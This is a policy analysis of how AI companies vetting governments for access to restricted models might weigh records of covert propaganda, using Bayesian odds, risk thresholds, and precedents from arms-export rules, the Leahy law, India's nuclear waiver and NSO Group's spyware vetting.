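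The dataset of online campaigns allows a rough check of whether governments that deceive their own citizens also deceive foreigners. Martin and colleagues attribute domestic campaigns to 18 governments and foreign campaigns to seven. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela ran both, so 22 per cent of the governments with a domestic campaign also ran a foreign one. Egypt, Iran and the United Arab Emirates ran only foreign campaigns, and they make up less than 2 per cent of the roughly 175 states without a domestic campaign.

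The difference is large, and the researchers suspect that Russia and China built their foreign campaigns on their experience at home. But reporters investigating a government's domestic trolls are also more likely to notice its foreign ones. Even in this group, 14 of the 18 governments had no foreign campaign on record. Domestic and foreign trolling also require much the same skills, unlike propaganda and bioweapons.

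The available evidence on hacking is mainly about Russia. SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026) summarises findings by Google's threat researchers that Russian influence campaigns often coincide with destructive cyberattacks, espionage and leaks of stolen material. Sometimes one agency carries out both the hacking and the influence campaign. In 2018 American prosecutors charged 12 officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with hacking the Democratic Party and releasing the stolen documents through false personas. DFRLab notes that investigators have also attributed Storm-1516 to the GRU. But the GRU's hacking is already well documented, so Storm-1516 gives a gatekeeper little extra reason to suspect the agency of it.

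Many of the people identified in the propaganda record do work other than hacking, which makes the record less useful for finding hackers whom nobody had yet identified. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation “Storm-1516”* (Hock, 2026) reports on leaked data from the devices of John Mark Dougan, an American living in Russia who is considered the operation's architect. The data show that a think tank with government ties financed him, which connects him to the state's propaganda but not to its hacking.

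The Social Design Agency looks similarly specialised. Martin (2026) reports in *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* that in November 2026 the EU imposed new sanctions on the agency and 24 of its staff, including caricaturists, media monitors and a system administrator. On the same day, the EU put the pro-Russian hacking group NoName057(16) on a separate list for cyberattacks.

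Propaganda and the surveillance or harassment of dissidents can be part of the same operation. According to US charges from 2023, Chinese police officers used false accounts both to spread propaganda and to harass critics abroad. The harassment is direct evidence of a willingness to persecute dissidents, so a gatekeeper doesn't have to infer it from the propaganda.

The subject of a campaign may also matter more than the fact that a state ran one. Martin and colleagues list a Russian effort to obscure the Syrian government's responsibility for chemical attacks. Covering for such attacks reveals something about a state's attitude to banned weapons, which is relevant if it asks for a biological model. A campaign to improve a country's image abroad would not reveal this.

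These cases, the reputation studies and the datasets of online campaigns do not show whether states that run covert propaganda are more likely to hack, spy on dissidents or develop banned weapons. A proper test would compare states that run such propaganda with states that don't, accounting for size and wealth. A large, rich state can afford more propagandists, hackers and weapons laboratories, so all three could rise together even if none of them helped to predict the others among states of similar size and wealth.

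### What breaks the inference

A change of government can make an old record misleading. Before South Korea's 2012 presidential election, agents of its National Intelligence Service secretly posted comments online to help the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. After Park was removed from office in 2017, the service's own inquiry exposed more of the operation, and in 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a four-year prison sentence for its former director. A gatekeeper who held the operation against the new government would have penalized it for conduct it had helped to expose. But elections don't always bring such a break, and the old record is still a good guide if a new leader keeps the same contractor on the same budget.

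A state may also lose its reason for an operation while the same people stay in power. Two campaigns in the 2020 dataset aimed to isolate Qatar. They came to light after Facebook removed accounts from Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all of which had cut ties with Qatar in 2017. The three governments agreed to restore relations in January 2021, so they had much less reason to continue. But campaigns from the same countries had also tried to influence politics in Libya, and the agreement with Qatar did not remove that motive.

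Another problem is that a country's record may combine the work of rival agencies that barely cooperate. Russia's record, for instance, includes operations that investigators have traced to the GRU, the SVR and the presidential administration. Renshon and colleagues acknowledge that "the country" in their study is a bundle of agents and institutions. Researchers can seldom separate these in the data. Martin and colleagues could not identify any responsible actor in about a quarter of foreign campaigns, and they did not try to distinguish those who gave the orders from those who carried them out.

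Finally, a state that gains a new capability may do things it has never done. According to Meta's 2026 report, surveillance companies license their tools to governments that would not otherwise have them. Some of those governments presumably had no record of hacking phones only because they lacked the means. If Press is right that conduct depends on power and interests, access to a restricted model changes a state's power and so makes its past conduct a weaker guide. A small state's clean record gives a gatekeeper little reason for confidence if the state employed nobody who could break into a foreign network. A state has shown much more restraint if it has had skilled hackers for years, and strong reasons to use them against its neighbours, but has not done so.

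## How far should a documented operation shift the decision?

A gatekeeper that finds a covert operation in an applicant's record still has to decide whether to grant access. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives a way to work out how much the finding should matter. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so that a 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

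odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the applicant would misuse access than if it would not. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of misuse unchanged.

Intelligence analysts have tried this method on the intentions of foreign governments. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA research in which analysts estimated how probable the latest report would be if a war was coming and if it was not, rather than judging directly whether one was coming. If a government is twice as likely to move troops to a border when it is about to attack as when it is not, the ratio of the two probabilities for a report of such a move is 2.

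### An invented example

In this example, all the figures are invented. A restricted model attracts applications from 1,000 states, more than exist, to keep the numbers whole. If they got it, 200 would misuse it, so the gatekeeper starts with a 20 per cent chance of misuse for each state. Of those 200, 90 per cent (180) have run a covert information operation, as have 30 per cent (240) of the other 800. Investigators document 60 per cent of the operations in each group, which puts 108 would-be misusers and 144 other states on record.

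Would-be misusers are three times as likely as other states to have a documented operation (54 per cent against 18), a likelihood ratio of 3. A documented operation therefore raises the odds of misuse from 1:4 to 3:4, which more than doubles the gatekeeper's estimate, from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent. Even so, most states with a documented operation would have used the model properly. Of the 748 states with clean records, 92 would misuse the model, so a clean record lowers the chance to about 12 per cent.

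These results depend heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Chance of misuse after a documented operation | Chance of misuse after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 12% |
| Investigators document only 10% of operations | 43% | 19% |
| 80% of the other states run operations too | 22% | 18% |
| Investigators wrongly blame 5% of the states that ran none | 39% | 13% |
| Investigators document only 10% and wrongly blame 5% | 27% | 19% |
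| Investigators document only 20% of would-be misusers' operations, but 60% of other states' | 20% | 20% |

A clean record is weak evidence of restraint when few operations are documented. If investigators document a tenth of operations, nearly every state has a clean record, and having one lowers the chance of misuse by only one percentage point. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) advises CIA analysts to ask, when evidence they would expect is missing, whether anyone has looked for it (chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*). Investigators scrutinize some states more closely than others, so a clean record can be informative for some applicants but almost meaningless for others.

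A practice that nearly all states share doesn't help to tell them apart. If 80 per cent of the harmless states run covert operations too, a documented one moves the estimate only from 20 per cent to 22. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives an example from the CIA's forecasts of war in the Middle East in the 1970s. An analyst starts with a 10 per cent chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria, then hears Israel's finance minister describe the economy as one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks the minister would almost certainly say this if an attack were coming (99 per cent) but would probably say it even if none were (80 per cent). The remark therefore raises the analyst's estimate to only 12 per cent.

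False accusations weaken a documented operation as evidence of future misuse, and they weaken it more when investigators document few real operations. With a 5 per cent rate of false attribution, investigators in the example wrongly blame 29 states, 28 of which would not have misused the model. If they also document 60 per cent of real operations, these errors are a small share of all findings, and the chance of misuse after a documented operation falls only from 43 per cent to 39. If they document 10 per cent, the errors outnumber the correct findings against states that would not misuse the model, and the chance of misuse falls to 27 per cent.

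A gatekeeper can also allow for doubt about whether a government was behind a particular operation. Suppose an investigator is 73 per cent sure that it was. The chance of misuse is 43 per cent if the finding is right and 12 per cent, the figure for states with clean records, if it is wrong. The weighted average is about 35 per cent. But the 73 per cent is hard to judge fairly. Zlotnick notes that an analyst's view of a report's accuracy depends on what the analyst already believes. In 1962, someone who thought Moscow would never be so foolish as to send missiles to Cuba would tend to doubt refugees who said they had seen them. A gatekeeper may likewise accept a thin report about a rival and question a solid one about an ally.

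### The threshold for access

The gatekeeper then needs to know how high a chance of misuse is too high. Call the chance of misuse p, the benefit if the recipient uses the model well B, and the harm if it misuses the model H. Granting access brings an expected benefit of (1 − p) × B and an expected harm of p × H. The benefit is larger when

p < B / (B + H)

If the harm would be four times the benefit, the line is 1/5, or 20 per cent. A state with a documented operation (43 per cent) is then over the line, and a state with a clean record (12 per cent) is under it.

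Doctors use the same calculation. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains a model by Pauker and Kassirer for a doctor who can't do any more tests. The doctor should treat the patient if the chance of disease is above 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Refusing access is like giving the treatment, and misuse is like the disease. The gatekeeper avoids harm by refusing a misuser and loses the benefit of access by refusing a good user, so B and H swap places, which gives the formula above.

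Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome both in the chance of disease and in the harm the disease causes. A gatekeeper can make a related mistake by multiplying the chance that a recipient will break any of its terms, however trivial, by the harm of the worst breach imaginable. The probability and the harm have to refer to the same kind of misuse.

In the invented example, the record changes the decision only if the harm is between about 1.3 and 7 times the benefit. The gatekeeper should accept even states with a documented operation if the harm is smaller, and refuse even states with a clean record if it is larger.

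The size of H depends mainly on the model. H should include only harm that the recipient could not do without access, so it is small for a model that writes only slightly better posts than public models do. A model that finds unknown software flaws can do much more harm, but B is also large because defenders can use it to fix the same flaws. For a model that could help someone design a pathogen, H might be 99 times B, which puts the line at 1 per cent. An applicant that starts with a 20 per cent probability of misuse would then need favourable evidence about 25 times as probable from a safe recipient as from a would-be misuser. The clean propaganda record in the example is only 1.8 times as probable, so it would be far too weak to justify access.

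Companies' rules show a similar pattern without the numbers. OpenAI, for example, requires stronger verification for its most permissive cyber model. In *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber*, its application form for verified cyber access, OpenAI accepts that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A gatekeeper should accept this if it also counts the benefit to defenders. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI looks at their biosafety and security controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a ceiling on capability above which nobody should build or deploy a system. Above that ceiling, H in the formula is so large that no applicant could be safe enough.

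Two gatekeepers with the same evidence may disagree because they value the outcomes differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, and the treatment threshold moves in proportion to that weight. A company that would be blamed for misuse, but gains little when a foreign hospital avoids an attack, will probably set a stricter threshold for access than the public interest requires.

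### Which evidence matters most

Past conduct is likely to be most informative when it closely resembles the misuse that the gatekeeper fears. Research on criminal records gives this some support. In *Extension of Current Estimates of Redemption Times*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2012) studied about 16,000 people convicted after a first adult arrest in New York in 1980. Among those first arrested at the age of 25 to 30 and arrested again within five years, 62 per cent of people first arrested for property crime had a second arrest for property crime and 12 per cent for violence. For people first arrested for violence, the figures were 25 per cent for property crime and 36 per cent for violence. Nobody has produced comparable figures for states, which may behave differently from individuals, but until somebody does, it seems reasonable to rank evidence by how closely it resembles the feared misuse.

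Misuse of earlier access to a restricted model should weigh most, because the recipient broke almost the same promise under almost the same temptation. The gatekeeper may also have its own logs, which leave less doubt about who was responsible. If 30 per cent of would-be misusers had committed such a breach and only 1 per cent of other applicants had, the ratio would be 30, and finding one breach would raise the chance of misuse from 20 per cent to 88. But most applicants have never had such access, so this evidence is usually unavailable.

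Misuse of a similar capability comes next. For example, a police force might buy phone-hacking software, promise to use it only to pursue kidnappers, and then turn it on journalists. That would show how the force treats limits on a powerful tool. What counts as similar depends on the request. Phone hacking is close to misuse of a cyber model, but for a biological model, a state's breach of a commitment on dangerous pathogens would be more relevant.

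Covert information operations are weaker evidence than operations that used capabilities similar to the requested model's, because they involve a different tool and usually lower stakes. If the request is for a cyber model, an operation that published stolen emails counts as using similar capabilities, because somebody had to break in to get the emails.

A gatekeeper can learn very little from open propaganda, since almost every government produces it. But its content occasionally matters. If state television keeps calling for attacks on a neighbour's power stations, that is relevant to a request for a model that could help carry them out.

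Form of government should rank last because it isn't conduct. It groups states together regardless of how much they have misused, and an applicant cannot improve its standing by behaving well. An autocracy may have fewer courts and reporters able to stop or expose misuse, which is a good reason to ask whether anyone independent oversees the agency that is applying. A gatekeeper can check that directly, and a democracy's intelligence service may also do badly on it. The order of the last two is debatable, since form of government at least differs between applicants. But a gatekeeper that used it to set the starting estimate must not count it again as evidence.

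### Age, repetition, authorisation and remedy

US officials face a similar problem when they decide whether to give a person access to classified information. The *DOD CAF Whole Person Factsheet* (2021), from DCSA, the Pentagon's security-vetting agency, lists factors such as how serious, frequent and recent the conduct was, the motive, any rehabilitation and the likelihood that it will recur. An older version of the rules in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, adds "knowledgeable participation". Neither source gives the factors weights, but most of the factors make sense for states as well.

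Old evidence loses value because governments change their minds. Zlotnick suggests that an analyst might specify, on first seeing an item, how fast it will lose its value. Suppose a gatekeeper decides that the ratio for a covert operation falls to its square root every five years. A ratio of 3 becomes 1.7 after five years and 1.3 after ten, and the chance of misuse falls from 43 per cent to 30 and then 25. The rate is a guess, but fixing it beforehand stops a gatekeeper from discounting an ally's operations faster than a rival's.

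This kind of decay never takes the estimate below 20 per cent, because forgetting an operation only returns the estimate to its starting point. Lowering it further requires evidence that the state has behaved well since the operation. Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022) likewise argue in *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* that employers should estimate the risk of job applicants with convictions at the time of the background check, taking into account what they have done since their last offence. In records covering more than a million people in North Carolina, the risk of reoffending fell rapidly with each period free of convictions. After enough time, even people first rated the highest risk looked similar to those rated the lowest. Years without a documented operation should lower the estimate for a state only if investigators would probably have noticed one.

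How long a record stays relevant also depends on how much risk the gatekeeper can accept. Blumstein and Nakamura estimated how long people first arrested for violence must go without another arrest before their risk of one drops to a chosen level. It took four to seven years to reach 10 per cent, but 11 to 15 years to reach 3 per cent. By the same logic, a gatekeeper could ignore a ten-year-old operation when granting access to a mildly risky model, but still consider it when the model is very dangerous.

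Repeated operations are worse than one, but it is easy to exaggerate how much worse. If a gatekeeper multiplies the odds of misuse by 3 for each of two operations, the chance of misuse reaches 69 per cent. That is correct only if running one operation makes a state no more likely to have run another, both among would-be misusers and among other states. But a state that has hired a propaganda contractor will tend to use it again, whether or not it would misuse a model. If the second operation is only 1.2 times as likely from a would-be misuser as from another state, the two together give 47 per cent. Schweitzer reports that CIA analysts who thought two items overlapped had to rate only one of them. A second operation adds more if it began after the leadership had promised to stop, because it then also shows a broken promise.

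The level of authorisation also affects the ratio. If a regional office ran an operation without permission, the ratio may be close to 1 when a different ministry applies, but it will be higher if the leadership found out and promoted the people responsible.

Remedies need slightly different reasoning, because they can change future conduct as well as reveal intentions. Zlotnick illustrates this with President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba. Kennedy hoped the warnings would keep the missiles away, but an analyst applying the rule mechanically would reason that he was likelier to give them if missiles were on their way, and would raise the odds of their arrival. Zlotnick instead imagines that the odds were even before the event and judges directly what they would be after it.

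A gatekeeper can estimate a ratio in the same way when a government disbands the unit behind an operation, prosecutes its managers and opens its files. If these steps would lower even odds of misuse to 1 to 3, their ratio is one third. In the example, that cancels the effect of the documented operation and returns the probability of misuse to 20 per cent. A statement of regret should count for much less, because a government that plans to continue can issue one just as easily.

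### Are the numbers only guesses?

Nobody knows what share of would-be misusers run covert operations, and a formula can make a guess look like a measurement. The starting estimate is also open to dispute. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) explain that many people doubt anyone can assign a probability to a unique event, while others reply that every event is unique in some way and that its probability depends on which group of events it is compared with. A gatekeeper would get different figures by starting from the share of states that misused spyware than from the share that broke export agreements.

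Analysts who leave out the numbers are still guessing. Zlotnick reports that defenders of the numbers reply that analysts disagree just as much without them, only less visibly. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good.

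In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested whether precise figures are better than words. They took 888,328 forecasts about world politics by 1,832 people and rounded them into broad bands matching common verbal expressions. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the detail in the original figures carried information. But every question in that study had an outcome that judges could record. A state's misuse of a model may never be discovered, so a gatekeeper has much less chance to learn whether its estimates are accurate.

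In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) report survey experiments with national security professionals. Decision-makers given numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But participants who had to produce the numbers themselves became more overconfident, especially those with the worst judgment. This suggests that a gatekeeper should have several people make separate estimates rather than leave the estimate to whoever makes the decision.

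The CIA worked in roughly that way. According to Schweitzer, each analyst rated the evidence alone. When names appeared beside the results, a few analysts adjusted their ratings to get the answer they wanted, but this almost stopped once the agency removed the names. A company whose sales staff want a government as a customer could expect similar pressure. Schweitzer calls the CIA's inputs "educated guesses" and admits that the method's predictive value was hard to know. It had correctly forecast that no war would break out in the periods studied, but it had not yet been tested in a period when one did.

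Rough numbers are good enough when every plausible value leads to the same decision. Suppose the starting chance of misuse is between 10 and 30 per cent and the ratio is between 1.5 and 5. After a documented operation, the chance is between 14 and 68 per cent. If the line for refusing access is 1 per cent, the gatekeeper should refuse. If the line is 75 per cent, the gatekeeper should accept. If the line is 20 per cent, the propaganda record is not enough to decide, and the gatekeeper should look for better evidence rather than argue over small differences in the estimates.

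### Will states hide whatever counts against them?

Once a record affects access, states have a new reason to keep operations out of it. The states with the most to hide will probably try hardest, which is worse for the gatekeeper than if all states hid equally well. In the last row of the table, investigators document a fifth of would-be misusers' operations and three fifths of everyone else's, and the record no longer helps the gatekeeper tell the two groups apart. If would-be misusers hid their operations even better, a documented operation would count in a state's favour, because would-be misusers would be less likely than other states to have one on record.

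*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a similar problem. A firm deals with one customer after another. An honest firm always supplies good quality, while an opportunistic one chooses each time and can cheaply erase the record of a bad sale. Customers see the records that remain, but they don't know how many are missing or how long the firm has been in business. A short record without complaints is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and a firm can show its honesty only through a long series of good sales. Pei proves that when firms expect to last a long time, even a small share of opportunists can eliminate the gains from building a reputation.

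Unlike these firms, states cannot simply delete an investigator's report. Pei concentrates on the case where erasing a bad record is easier than behaving well, and independent investigators make erasing harder. Observed good conduct should therefore count for more than an absence of scandal. A state that has used a less powerful model under audit for five years has evidence in its favour that it could not have produced by hiding things.

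The extra concealment may also be modest. States that run covert operations already try to avoid exposure, since it can bring account removals and sanctions. They also can't hide operations that investigators documented before the rule existed. They could, however, move more of the work to contractors, so that investigators find the operation but cannot show that the state ordered it.

Rival states would also have a new incentive to run operations that seem to come from a competitor, so that the competitor loses access. If such operations raised the rate of false attribution in the example from 5 to 10 per cent, the chance of misuse after a documented operation would fall from 39 to 35 per cent. A gatekeeper should therefore be more careful about attribution when an operation comes to light just as the accused state is applying for access.

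Counting a documented operation against a state could also discourage governments from investigating themselves. If a gatekeeper gave no credit for such inquiries, South Korea's new government in 2017 would have had a better chance of access if it had left the files on the 2012 operation closed. Giving some credit for voluntary disclosure is worthwhile even when the gatekeeper isn't sure the state has reformed, because otherwise the gatekeeper would learn less about the next applicant.

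## What has vetting governments achieved in arms exports and spyware sales?

Governments have long had to decide which other governments to trust with weapons, military aid and nuclear technology, and spyware companies now make similar decisions about phone-hacking tools. Many of these suppliers have written rules for weighing a buyer's past conduct. The rules are often sensible, but they have seldom stopped a sale that the supplier badly wanted to make. Several governments that passed a spyware company's checks later spied on journalists and political opponents.

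### The EU's criteria for arms exports

When a company in the European Union wants to export arms, its national government judges the application against eight criteria in Common Position 2008/944, which binds all member states. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* revised the criteria in April 2025.

| Criterion | Subject | What the exporting government must do |
|---|---|---|
| One | Treaties and arms embargoes | Refuse if the export would conflict with them |
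| Two | Human rights and the laws of war | Refuse if there is a clear risk that the arms might serve repression or other serious violations |
| Three | Conflict inside the buyer's country | Refuse if the arms would provoke or prolong it |
| Four | Regional peace | Refuse if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the arms aggressively against another country |
| Five | Security of EU states and their allies | Take it into account |
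| Six | The buyer's behaviour toward other countries | Take its record into account |
| Seven | Diversion | Consider the risk |
| Eight | The buyer's economy | Take into account whether the purchase would seriously hamper development |

The buyer's past matters under several of these criteria. For Criterion Two, the Council of the European Union (2025) tells governments in its official guide to look at the "current and past record" of both the agency that will use the arms and the country in general. It notes that establishing a clear risk that a buyer *might* misuse arms takes less evidence than establishing a clear risk that it *will*. Criterion Four covers whether the buyer has ever pursued a territorial claim by force or threatened to. Criterion Six covers its record on terrorism, the use of force and arms control. Criterion Seven includes its record of respecting limits on re-export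 and its technical ability to protect what it buys.

The guide also explains how a state can recover from a bad record. Officials should ask whether it has accepted independent monitoring, and whether a change of government gives confidence that practice will change. But a long time without publicised repression is "not on its own a reliable measure" that the risk has gone. This is stricter than discounting old evidence at a fixed rate, and it makes sense where repression is hard to see from outside.

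None of the eight criteria mentions propaganda or covert influence. Criterion Six could cover them, because its list of relevant conduct is open-ended, but the conduct it names is closer to what a buyer could do with weapons. This supports ranking evidence by how closely it resembles the misuse a supplier fears.

Each government applies the EU criteria for itself, and governments can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia while France continued them. Britain, which was still applying the EU criteria, also continued to supply the Saudi-led air war in Yemen. Campaigners had begun a court case against the sales in 2016, and in June 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully because they had never decided whether earlier air strikes had broken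 the laws of war. The court required them to assess the record but left the decision to them. Ministers stopped granting new licences for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen, though deliveries under existing licences continued. In July 2020 they concluded that any violations had been isolated incidents and resumed licensing.

Statistical studies suggest that European promises to weigh human rights had little effect on who got weapons. *The organized hypocrisy of ethical foreign policy* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) found little evidence that abusive governments received fewer arms from Britain, France, Germany and the United States after the Cold War. The political scientist Jennifer Erickson reached a similar conclusion about EU members, which had adopted a common code on arms exports in 1998. Both studies use data from before the code became binding in 2008. Their data also cannot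 capture buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal, so the studies may understate what the rules achieved.

The Libyan case suggests that the binding version had limits too. The EU lifted its arms embargo in 2004, after Muammar Gaddafi had given up his programmes to develop chemical and other banned weapons. In 2009 member states licensed more than €250 million of military exports to Libya. They suspended the sales in early 2011, when his forces were already firing on protesters. Giving up the weapons programmes was weak evidence of how he would treat protesters.

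Suppliers can also misjudge who will end up with the arms. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, reported in 2017 that the United States and Saudi Arabia had bought arms in eastern Europe and passed them to groups in Syria, despite promising the exporters not to transfer the arms without permission. Islamic State obtained some of these weapons, including an anti-tank missile that reached its fighters within about two months of leaving the EU. Even a close ally can have a bad record on diversion. Exporters can learn of such records only if somebody traces the weapons, and the Council of the European Union (2026) renewed funding for this tracing in March.

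When a European government refuses an export, it informs the others, and any of them that wants to approve essentially the same sale within three years must consult it first. The Australia Group, in which governments coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, has a similar rule. AI companies could easily copy this practice but have published no equivalent, so a state that one company turns down can apply to another without the second company knowing about the refusal.

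### The Leahy law

American law on military aid sets conditions for individual units rather than whole countries. Senator Patrick Leahy sponsored the original provisions in the 1990s, and the State and Defense Departments now each have a permanent version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025), both bar aid to a unit of a foreign army or police force if there is "credible information" that it has committed a gross violation of human rights. In practice that mainly means torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance or rape by people acting with official authority.

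"Credible information" is a low standard of proof. An official needs enough to reasonably believe that the violation happened, and may not dismiss a report merely because its source has criticised American policy. A low standard is easier to defend for refusing a benefit than for imprisoning someone. It also suits cases where the accused control most of the evidence, as units that torture prisoners usually do.

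American embassies begin the checks, and officials in Washington usually continue them. In the early 2010s, the State Department vetted well over 100,000 units and people a year and rejected about 1 per cent. The low rejection rate could mean that most recipients were clean, that embassies avoided nominating units they knew would fail, or that officials had little information about many of them.

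A barred unit can regain aid under the State Department's version of the law if the foreign government is taking effective steps to bring those responsible to justice, and under the Defense Department's version if it has taken "all necessary corrective steps". The two departments agreed on a joint policy for such remedies in 2015 (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Tom Malinowski, then the State Department's top human rights official, called remedy fundamental to the law's purpose, according to the United States Institute of Peace. The chance to regain aid gives a government a reason to investigate its own soldiers instead of hiding what they did, which a permanent ban would encourage.

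What counts as an adequate remedy is open to dispute. In 2024 the State Department found that an Israeli battalion, Netzah Yehuda, had committed gross violations in the West Bank. It decided that August that Israel had remedied them, so the battalion stayed eligible. Israeli military prosecutors had declined to bring charges over the death of an elderly Palestinian-American whom the battalion's soldiers had detained. The Congressional Research Service cites reports in which former officials said the process for Israel differs from that for other countries.

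The Leahy law also has large gaps. It applies to US-funded aid, but not to weapons that foreign governments buy with their own money. It therefore did not apply in 2017, when the United States approved the sale of 12 attack aircraft to Nigeria months after the Nigerian air force had mistakenly bombed a camp for displaced people and killed more than 100. The United States also gives some aid without knowing which unit will receive it. Since 2022, the State Department has had to give governments receiving such aid a list of barred units and get their written agreement not to pass the aid to those units.

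Just Security, a legal journal, reports that human rights advocates think officials apply the law too loosely, while many officials privately see it as an irritant or a danger to national security. Still, judging units individually suits AI access well. A company can give accounts to a state's hospital-security team and refuse its military intelligence service. But it would then face the Americans' problem of making sure the team does not share its access.

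### India's nuclear exemption

India's case shows how a supplier can accept a good record in place of a formal commitment. India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier governments responded by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports. For most sales, the group later required recipients to place all their nuclear facilities under international inspection, unless the treaty recognised them as nuclear-weapon states. India could not meet that requirement without opening its weapons programme to inspectors.

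In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the condition and allowed sales to the country's inspected civilian facilities. *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists seven Indian commitments and actions as grounds. India had agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, had concluded an inspection agreement for the civilian ones, and promised to accept more intrusive inspections. It had refrained from passing on technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, had set up national export controls, and promised to follow the group's guidelines. It would also continue the voluntary halt to nuclear testing that it began after its 1998 tests.

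India's prime minister, in Outlook India's *Statement by the Prime Minister on the final outcome of the meeting*, called the exemption a recognition of his country's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials". That description fit India's record of not spreading weapons technology to others much better than its record of using foreign technology as its suppliers intended. India denied having broken its promise to Canada and described the 1974 test as a peaceful explosion. The group in effect gave more weight to India's later restraint in exports than to what it had done with an import 34 years before.

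It is hard to tell how much India's record mattered, because the United States also wanted India as a strategic partner and customer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) describes a consensus decision on an American draft about India alone, rather than a test open to any country. Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty, sought a similar arrangement and did not get one. Its record was far worse, since Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in its nuclear programme, had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But Pakistan also had less support in Washington, so either factor could explain the outcome.

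The exemption did not clearly state what would end it. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) pointed out that it makes no direct reference to future Indian tests. Members who think circumstances have changed can call for consultations. The group later banned sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the treaty, though India had not conducted another test. According to The Hindu, India's foreign minister replied that its partners must honour the 2008 understanding. A supplier that wants a recipient to keep behaving well should tell it in advance which conduct would end access, and should not tighten the terms while the recipient is complying.

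Critics of the exemption also argued that inspections could not stop it from helping India's weapons programme. If India could buy uranium abroad for its power stations, it could use more of its own for bombs, even if all the imported uranium stayed under inspection. An AI model could free up resources in the same way. A state that uses one to find flaws in its own networks might move its human experts to attacking other countries, without misusing the model.

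### NSO Group's vetting

Spyware is the closest precedent for controlled access to AI because a private company decides which governments may use a powerful digital tool. The Israeli company NSO Group licenses Pegasus, which secretly extracts data from phones, to state agencies. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* reported 60 customers in 40 countries, of which about half were intelligence agencies and most of the rest were police.

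NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* explains how the company chose its customers. Staff combined nine outside indexes, on subjects such as press freedom, corruption and the rule of law, into a country score from 1 to 100. They rejected any country below 25, a cutoff the company had raised from 20 in 2021. They then graded the proposed deal from A to D, based on factors such as the product, the agency's mission and the length of the licence. The score and grade together determined whether the deal was low, moderate or elevated risk, and how much further checking it needed. Further checks could include searches of local news, interviews with the agency and an opinion from a local lawyer.

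NSO's managers reviewed every proposed deal, and a committee of the board could veto the riskiest. The company kept a list of 58 countries to which it would not sell. Exports of its Pegasus spyware also needed a licence from Israel's defence ministry, which turned down some applications that NSO had approved. Customers promised to use the software only against terrorism and serious crime.

On paper, NSO's vetting takes more account of a state's past conduct than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has published about choosing recipients. NSO has also released figures on the results, though it has become less open. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*, a January 2026 article, gives the figures for 2024 and describes the latest report.

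| Period or report | New business refused over human rights | Investigations of possible misuse | Customers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 and early 2021 | 15% of proposed Pegasus deals | 12, of which 5 went beyond a preliminary review | 1 |
| 2021 to 2023 | About 10% of proposed deals | 19 | 6 suspended or ended, losing $57 million |
| 2024 | More than $20 million | 3 | 1 |
| Report of January 2026 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

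These figures show that NSO gave up some revenue, but not whether it refused the right customers. In July 2021, a group of journalists and researchers called the Pegasus Project published an investigation based on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers of possible targets. According to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the list included nearly 200 journalists from 24 countries, as well as opposition politicians, lawyers and heads of state, and the investigators identified 11 countries as potential clients. A number's presence on the list did not prove that anyone had hacked the phone, and NSO denied that it was a list of Pegasus targets. But Amnesty International examined 67 of the phones and found traces of an attempted or successful Pegasus attack on 37.

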